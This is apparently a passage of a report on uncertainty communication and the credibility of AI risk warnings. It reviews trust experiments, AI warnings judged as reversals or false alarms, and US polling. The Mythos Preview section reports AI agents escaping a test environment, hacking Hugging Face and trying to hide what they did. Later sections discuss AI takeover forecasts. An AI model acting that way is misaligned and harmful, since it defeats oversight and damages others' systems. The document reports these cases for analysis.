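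The trial that most closely tests a withdrawn reassurance is *When evidence changes* (2024), by Dries, McDowell and colleagues. They told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a fictitious COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle, and later told them that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had stated its uncertainty in the first announcement. Giving a reason for the uncertainty, such as incomplete patient records, did no harm. Participants were mostly young and educated. Dries also told Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that the experiment was too artificial to show whether more candour would have preserved trust during the pandemic.

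### What candour costs at the start

On average, mentioning uncertainty doesn't immediately reduce people's trust in the source, though many officials avoid it because they fear it will. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust. Twenty-three of them found no clear effect in either direction.

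The average doesn't show that numbers and words affect trust differently. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field test with readers of the BBC News website. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed uncertainty in words instead of a numerical range. The BBC test is one of the few field tests of any remedy, but it measured how readers reacted to a new figure, before any revision.

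A later study with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries found much the same for COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, vague wording lowered trust in both. But the paper itself, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that vague wording lowered trust in the source only in the first of its two studies.

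The public's response also depends on why experts are uncertain. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covered 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a source very slightly more credible (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect on attitudes (d = −0.12). An agency can therefore expect a better reception if it gives one range that covers its experts' views than if each expert announces a different figure.

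Telling people that the evidence is poor reduces trust more. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, participants who read that the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than those who read that it was of high quality. That response is reasonable, but it is a problem for an official who wants people to act before better evidence arrives. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) report three experiments with 6,489 people, who reacted more strongly to signs of low quality than to signs of high quality.

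### Who responds badly to stated uncertainty

Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, tested how 596 Americans responded to a hypothetical change in health advice. Officials first advised against sanitising mobile phones daily, then recommended it after more research. Half of the participants also learned at the start that the first advice was based on a study of landline phones.

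The effect of disclosure depended on whether people already agreed with the final advice. Among those who had said beforehand that they were unlikely or only moderately likely to sanitise their phones, 67 percent of those who knew about the landlines accepted the final advice, compared with 55 percent of those who did not. Among those who had said they were likely to sanitise them, disclosure reduced acceptance from 93 to 82 percent. Only about a quarter of participants had said they were likely to, so disclosure raised acceptance by about 6 percentage points overall.

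Disclosure also lowered the odds of accepting the first advice by 37 percent. That did no harm in this trial because the first advice was wrong, but officials don't know in advance which recommendations they will have to withdraw. The trial is also an odd test of uncertainty, because officials who base advice about mobile phones on a study of landlines look careless. People who already cleaned their phones may have concluded that such officials weren't worth listening to, even when their later advice was right.

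Experiments on other subjects suggest that prior beliefs do matter. Dries and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, one on whether COVID-19 vaccines can cause facial paralysis and one on extreme weather. As they had predicted, stated uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fit what people already believed, but it raised trust when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. An expert who attaches uncertainty to a warning may therefore gain some trust from doubters and lose some from people who were already worried.

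Stated uncertainty also has to match the evidence. A large body of research has found no link between vaccines and autism, and until 2025 the CDC's website said that vaccines do not cause autism. It now says that studies have not ruled out a link and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting one. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the new wording in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, they assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics.

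Unlike most of the others, this study used an agency's real words. However, the new text includes an accusation that health authorities ignored evidence as well as a statement of uncertainty, and the accusation may have caused much of the loss of trust. The experiment also compared readers of the two texts but didn't measure how people react when they notice that one has replaced the other. According to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine, the researchers advise agencies to document significant changes openly, match them to the evidence and test them on the public first.

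### Admitting a mistake

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments with 702 people in total. In the first, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictional psychologist. He either volunteered that his past study had weaknesses and that he now doubted its results, or said that it had no weaknesses. He then said that he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms under discussion in his field, such as publishing his data.

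Admitting the weaknesses raised ratings of Romberg's integrity and goodwill by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale and did not significantly change ratings of his expertise. His plans for reform had a much larger effect. When he admitted weaknesses, he scored 3.83 for integrity and goodwill if he rejected reform and 4.95 if he promised some reforms. Promising many reforms did not help him significantly more than promising some.

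The second experiment showed that self-criticism helped largely because experts lose trust when they insist that there are no flaws. Admitting a flaw may not gain them much trust. These results describe attentive readers, since the researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who completed the first experiment, most of them for misunderstanding the interview.

Romberg also corrected himself before anyone else did, over a study that had harmed nobody. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers thought a science blogger more honest and well-meaning, but less expert, after the blogger admitted exaggerating a finding. This trade-off favors a source whose honesty people doubt, such as TEPCO after Fukushima, and works against one that people think sincere but incompetent.

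Trust is harder to restore in a whole field than in one researcher. In the past 15 years, psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments without getting the original results. According to Altenmüller and colleagues, successful replications raise the public's trust, but one group of researchers found that neither explaining the failures nor describing new rules on openness restored trust in psychology. In another study, people who read about the proposed reforms trusted psychology less. They may have been surprised that scientists weren't already doing these things, but they had also just read about the failures, which the comparison groups had not.

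An agency that announces better procedures after a reversal could lose trust if people first learn from the announcement how poor the old procedures were. It has less trust to lose when most people already know about the mistake.

### Preparing people or explaining afterwards

Few researchers have compared preparation and repair in one experiment. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, participants worked with an artificial agent that gave them advice and then failed them. Stating uncertainty in the advice made no difference to trust before the failure, but after it, participants trusted the agent 0.43 points more if it had stated uncertainty. An apology then restored some of the lost trust. However, the experiment was small and the adviser was a machine.

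Other evidence suggests that explaining a change before it happens may matter less than it seems. Participants in Gretton and colleagues' study had lived through the changes in COVID-19 advice months before they read the forewarning, which came only before a reminder of those changes. In that sense it was an explanation after the fact, and it still worked. An agency that failed to prepare people for a change could therefore explain it at the start of the news conference announcing the new advice.

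*Informed decisions about public health and social measures* describes how health authorities and governments changed their messages during the pandemic without always giving candid reasons, so some people found them inconsistent and untruthful. But explaining a change afterwards has a weakness, because an agency that has just reversed itself has an obvious motive to call the change reasonable. If the agency predicts the change, people can check later whether it was telling the truth.

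### From online experiments to real agencies

These trials give agencies reasonable grounds for stating a numerical range when they have one. In most studies, including one with real news readers, stating a range barely reduced trust at first, and three separate teams found that it had some benefit when the evidence changed. The evidence for forewarning is weaker because it comes mainly from one paper.

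All of this evidence has the same gaps. Dries and colleagues found in their 2026 meta-analysis that most studies used fictitious settings with no real communicator, so participants had no history with the source. In the trials of changing evidence, the change came minutes after the first statement, when participants could easily remember the caveat. If the change came six months later, people might forget the caveat and remember only that an agency said a vaccine was safe.

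Preserving trust may also do little for uptake. In one experiment in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, researchers shifted trust in science by nearly half a standard deviation among more than 1,400 people, but their intentions to protect their health did not change. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review, concludes that attempts to make health authorities seem more trustworthy have little or no effect on behaviour, even when they raise trust. If that is right, the higher vaccination intentions in some of the uncertainty trials may have come mostly from what people expected of the vaccine.

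Real agencies also have opponents, who can replay an old statement for years, but none of the trials of forewarning or stated uncertainty included an opponent. The nearest evidence comes from *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, an experiment with 2,167 people. Telling participants that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants also read a false claim that scientists disagree, but part of it survived if the researchers had first warned them that political groups spread such claims.

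Repetition by opponents would probably weaken a single explanation from a health agency at least as much. Climate scientists could tell people that the opposing claim was false, but an agency that once told healthy people not to wear masks can't call a recording of that advice false. The agency is better protected if its original statement included the uncertainty, because anyone who plays the whole recording will play the caveat too. Opponents can still leave the caveat out, as James Schlesinger did when he quoted the 1972 report on the coming ice age.

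An agency could test much of this itself the next time it expects to revise its advice. It could show randomly chosen visitors to its website a version that gives a range or warns that the advice may change, then compare how many in each group return for the update and book an appointment.

### Sounding urgent and uncertain at once

The remedies are hardest to use when people have to act quickly. Kreps and Kriner found that confident projections got more support at first, and in Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan's trial, candour made people less willing to accept the first advice. When Undark asked Dries whether officials should ever leave out uncertainties to get people to act, she called it a question of values, a choice between informing people and, for instance, getting most of them vaccinated.

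Officials can reduce the conflict by separating how sure they are about the danger from how sure they are about what to do. For example, engineers worried about a dam could tell the town, "There is a 10 to 40 percent chance that the dam will fail tonight. Leave now, because even a 10 percent chance is too high to stay. We will inspect it at dawn, and if it is sound we will tell you to come home." By the cost-loss rule, the advice to leave is right at either end of the range. Wei and Ren (2026), in *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, recommend that officials similarly say what is uncertain, what would change the advice and what people should do in the meantime. They offer this as a design principle and have not tested it.

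A speaker who gives a range needs one they can defend. They also have to explain why even its low end justifies acting, because weather researchers have found that people may ignore a low percentage. Someone who can say only that the danger is "possible" has to use the vague wording that people trust least. A speaker who tells people in advance that the advice may change has to name the event that would change it, such as the dawn inspection. Otherwise, the warning gives people a reason to wait and see.

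Admitting an earlier mistake requires saying what went wrong and what is now different, and an emergency phone alert has no room for that. If a dam's siren went off by mistake last year, the engineers should explain why and repair it long before they need people to leave.

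## AI warnings that have been seen as reversals or false alarms

People who warn about artificial intelligence and their critics often can't agree on whether a warning was mistaken. This is easier to settle with a dam's siren, because everyone can see whether the dam held. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

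Critics who call AI warnings reversals or false alarms often conflate three things. Some predictions have failed, which is evidence against the forecaster's competence. Other warnings describe a harm that might still happen, and its absence before the predicted date is little evidence either way. Some companies have acted against their own warnings, which is a reason to doubt their honesty but doesn't make the danger any smaller.

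### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, and added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, but in 2025 the United States was short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

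Hinton's prediction is the clearest failed one in the record, and he later corrected it, so it is also a revised forecast. He was predicting that AI would be useful, so it isn't a false alarm about danger, but it does give listeners a reason to trust his dates less.

Hinton has also erred by expecting AI to progress too slowly. In May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, he said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", so nobody can say that this forecast was too early until 2043. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

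### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

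Headlines, not OpenAI, called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though many people remember the phrase as OpenAI's description of a harmless program. The dangers OpenAI had named were far short of catastrophe. Still, GPT-2 did little harm, so the warning was a false alarm about that model. It was more accurate about the technology, since people now use later models for spam, fraud and propaganda.

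OpenAI had followed much of the advice from research on forewarning by stating its uncertainty and saying when it would revisit the question. The popular version of the story left out these caveats, as one might expect given that people in the experiments had to remember a caveat for only a few minutes. The timing also made the suspicion of a publicity stunt more believable, because OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next month and announced a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in July.

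### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton and hundreds of other experts in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

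The laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. But neither text gave a date or a probability, or said that GPT-4's successors would cause a disaster. Both called for precautions against a possible harm, so the lack of a disaster by 2026 doesn't make them false alarms. However, because no outcome could prove such warnings wrong, listeners can't check them, and the people who issue them can't gain credibility from them.

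Some proposals from 2023 set a threshold for dangerous models, and a few set it too low. A report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations in a class that could threaten human existence if their aims differed badly from those of their makers. Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, was above the lower limit and did no such damage. The report proposed rules and did not predict a catastrophe, but people who see strict rules proposed for a harmless product may well remember them as a prediction.

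The signatories' own conduct gave critics a stronger argument. Elon Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI. The three chief executives who signed the statement on extinction risk went on building more powerful models. They may have believed that a rival would build the technology less carefully if they stopped, but that belief would also suit anyone who wanted to continue.

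### Altman's changing advice on regulation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked a US Senate committee for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI systems. Eight days later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law. He then said it had no plans to leave. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous".

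In September 2026 Altman changed course again: he wanted to slow the most advanced models and let outside evaluators into OpenAI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said this would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) reports that he named two dangers: humans losing control of AI, and one person, company or country gaining enormous power through it. He gave no date or probability.

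Altman changed his advice, which was addressed mostly to lawmakers. He did not predict anything about regulation that later proved false, and he could consistently fear AI while disliking a particular law. But he went from supporting licensing before release to opposing required approval before release, and this reversal suited OpenAI, which by 2025 had far more to lose from delays. A listener can't easily tell whether he changed his advice because he had new views about what would work or because the new position was more profitable.

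### The moving date in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI later kills almost everyone.

The title *AI 2027* sounds like a prediction, but its writers did not mean it as a firm one. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast (the date by which he thought the event had a 50 percent chance of happening) when they started writing. Late in 2025, Kokotajlo said that their forecasts had already been "longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer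 still. According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, an OpenAI employee known as Roon replied "bro what," an understandable reaction given the title.

News reports then described a retreat, and in January 2026 the forecasters published a correction. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, their estimates had moved gradually, and they changed the default settings of their online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. A reader who compared one forecaster's old date with the other's new date could have mistaken the difference for a sudden revision.

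In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. On quantitative measures, AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario put in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and arrive in December 2027. An event predicted for December 2027 would slip to about May 2029. They later raised the estimate to 75 percent, which would move those dates to about August 2027 and late 2028. Forecasters may be generous when they grade their own work, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had given readers numbers to check.

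After that the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

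The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounted for most of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

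In about 20 months, the forecast has moved from 2027 to around 2029 and most of the way back. Someone who dismissed it as a false alarm in late 2025 did so too early. But a date that moves by a year or more within months is only a rough guide, and METR said that a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their model might contain errors. If 2027 ends without such an AI, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the November forecast, which said only "probably", will have missed.

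### GPT-5 and the reports that progress had stalled

The mockery of *AI 2027* came at a bad time for everyone who had warned of powerful AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Newport found in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the model was only marginally better than earlier ones at some tasks and worse at others. New Scientist saw signs of slowing progress, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

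Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objects that reviewers compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Companies were releasing models so often that each looked like a small improvement, even if overall progress had not slowed. The reviewers were also testing OpenAI's promises about its product, and a disappointing launch is weak evidence against a warning about what AI might do in five or ten years.

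Some people drew the stronger conclusion anyway. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "timelines keep expanding", Transformer reports. In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published interviews with researchers including Hinton, Kokotajlo, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner and Stuart Russell. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the piece opens, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer" ("doomer" is a common and often mocking name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity). The researchers were as worried as ever about the technology, but they had to defend their credibility to a public that thought GPT-5 had proved them wrong.

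Less than a year later, AI was advancing faster than it had before GPT-5. The claim that progress was ending had proved wrong long before most of the warnings it was meant to refute could have been tested. Critics who had cited GPT-5 as proof of a false alarm had extrapolated from a few months of disappointment, the same mistake they accused the forecasters of making.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to a few dozen organisations so they could fix their systems first. To people who remembered 2019, this looked like a repeat of OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model.

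This time the evidence came quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to break through the institute's simulated company network from start to finish, although the network was small and poorly defended. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

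The attack did little damage, and OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. But it shows that models can do in the real world what Anthropic had warned about, so this warning was not a false alarm. It is harder to say whether criminals would have done great harm with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept it from them. If the repairs worked, the warning will be hard to tell from a false alarm, as the one about the year 2000 bug was.

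### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) also quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, though he considered current models low-risk.

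Maxwell's headline changed Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" to "10%", and her article added a condition he had not stated, "without proper safeguards". Critics could hold him to that figure and condition in 2036.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That gives his warning a deadline between March and September 2027. But he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he won't be proved wrong if no such attack has happened by October 2027. Tests on a simulated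 network would be better evidence of whether a swarm has that capability.

Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but he writes that slowing down "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers could make good use of extra time with current models. If he is right, his advice changed because the facts changed, as the CDC's advice did when the Delta variant arrived. A suspicious reader will notice that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and is ahead of it today, so a slower race would suit Anthropic better now.

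In November the warnings became more urgent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The table sorts these cases as of December 2026.

| Warning or advice | Dated prediction | Harm so far | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
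| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | Failed | He did not warn of any | Revised forecast |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | None | Little from GPT-2 itself | False alarm about one model |
| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | None | No catastrophe | None so far |
| Altman on regulation, 2023 to 2026 | None | Not a claim about a specific harm | Changed instruction |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Still open | No catastrophe | Revised forecast |
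| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Small attacks by other models | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Open until 2036 | No catastrophe | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Open until September 2027 | No internet takeover | Changed instruction on slowing down |

### The case against the warners

The critics' best argument is that the warnings backfired, whether or not the predicted dates were wrong. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who announced the imminent arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as a human at most tasks) gave AI companies free publicity. He says this made the companies rich and convinced governments that they had to have the technology, which sped up the race the warners wanted to slow. Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and fears that nobody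 will listen when real AGI arrives.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) calls the September warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product sound powerful. He complains that journalists repeated round numbers such as 10 percent without asking for evidence. He writes that he can't tell whether a new alarm signals a real catastrophe or a company about to sell shares. He thinks this hurts the public because some dangers are, in his view, very serious, including AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure.

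These arguments are worth considering even for people who think the danger is great. Publicity can help a company whether or not its founders are sincere, and a claim can be both true and profitable. However, Marcus supported his case with a list of AI's limits from summer 2025 that is now outdated. He was then hard-pressed to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention, but a year later hundreds of them broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Jones writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, but METR published its estimate a month later. His list of old promises about spam, Mars and the metaverse shows that technology executives exaggerate, but none of those promises was a warning.

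In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks his concern comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that if the evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff do, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

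Anthropic has also changed its own rules. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that the company has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down by itself. When a company calls a danger urgent but keeps building, people have a fair reason to doubt either that it believes its warnings or that it will act with restraint, even if none of its predictions has failed.

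### Are the warnings marketing?

Companies that use fear to sell usually warn about someone else's product. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned on the dangers of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold. It is odder for an executive to say that his own product might kill everyone, and it would be odder still for Anthropic to want Hubinger to say, just before a share sale, that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

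The Edison comparison also suggests a stronger version of the charge, because a warning about AI in general applies to rivals' products too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI, which anyone can download, and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf observes that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs. Such rules could be sensible and also make money for Anthropic.

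Listeners who suspect a speaker's motive should give the warning less weight, but still some. In the earlier example, a warning from a source that is right 90 percent of the time raised a listener's estimate of a danger from 10 to 50 percent. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the speaker is a salesman who would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should rise only to about 16 percent. If the listener puts that chance at 10 percent, perhaps because the speaker has just resigned from a well-paid job, the estimate should rise to about 35 percent.

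Coxon's warning therefore deserves more weight than his former employer's, although a resignation can also bring fame. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. Hinton left Google before he began to warn in public, and Musk and Altman both warned of superhuman AI before they founded OpenAI. This is hard to explain as an attempt to sell a product they did not yet have, though it does not make them right about the danger.

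### How many false alarms is one disaster worth?

People who defend those warning about AI reply that critics rarely name a prediction that failed. Around the end of 2024, someone publicly asked on Twitter for a specific, dated prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved wrong, and nobody supplied one. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the worry about AI. Some people did respond with complaints about overly strict proposals and about people who warn of sudden disaster but refuse to give a date.

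Another reply, made by the investor Sarah Guo on the same panel as Roose, is that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electrocution by overhead wires, with good reason, but serious experts did not predict that either technology would wipe out humanity. When some members of the public feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, physicists told them it was safe, whereas many of the leading experts on AI are raising the alarm themselves.

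In their boldest reply, defenders of the warnings use the cost-loss rule to argue that there should be false alarms. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as the precautions, people break even by responding to 99 false alarms and one real one. The defenders would therefore rather score forecasters on their whole record than denounce each false alarm.

This arithmetic assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as readily as to the first. If each false alarm instead leads one in a hundred of the remaining listeners to stop responding, the community benefits overall only if no more than 68 false alarms come before the real one. If one in ten stop responding each time, the limit is 22, and by then only a tenth of the original listeners still respond when the disaster comes. After 11 false alarms, nearly a third would. The argument still supports speaking up about unlikely dangers,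 but people who can tell strong evidence from weak should sound the alarm only when the evidence is strong.

Nobody knows how many listeners each false alarm about AI drives away. Responses to tornado warnings suggest that people are fairly patient with false alarms, but people also see tornadoes destroy towns, which reminds them why the warnings exist. People who warn about AI and those who hear the warnings may also disagree about how much would be lost by slowing it down. A researcher who fears extinction will see a delay as a small loss by comparison, while someone who thinks extinction almost impossible will mainly see delayed medicines and lost income.

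Extinction warnings are also at a disadvantage because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The record can therefore contain only false alarms and unresolved warnings. Each year that humanity survives should count slightly against a forecaster who put the risk at 10 percent, and heavily against one who put it at 90 percent. Amodei treats smaller accidents like the attack on Hugging Face as early evidence of the larger danger. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that he sees no plausible path for models to improve themselves beyond human control, and that such warnings get more attention than their likelihood deserves.

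## How the public and officials have responded to AI warnings

American polls show no clear fall in concern about AI since 2023, when hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction risk. Concern should have fallen if people had tired of AI warnings. Officials have resisted some warnings and acted on others within days.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has regularly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It has used the same wording and surveyed at least 5,000 people each time.

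| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in those months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. No catastrophe followed over the next two years, and concern fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

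The question covers every worry about AI, from cheating at school to extinction. Someone who stopped worrying about extinction in 2024 but started to fear for their job would have given the same answer both times.

### Is AI developing too fast?

In 2026 pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a January poll of registered voters about the use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll of adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

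| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Only the AP-NORC poll came after the September warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others, and its main figure is almost the same as Pew's. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. Concern may therefore have held steady or fallen by up to about 10 points, depending on how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered if pressed. The polls show no sign that the September warnings raised concern much.

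Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved apart on AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. By then, President Trump had spoken against slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Some Republicans may have followed him, as some did on masks. But the polls came from different organisations with different samples, so part of the change may not be real.

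The polls also differ on age. In the Fox News poll, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast, but Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Young people may have become more worried about work during the year. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

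### Why these trends can't isolate the effect of failed warnings

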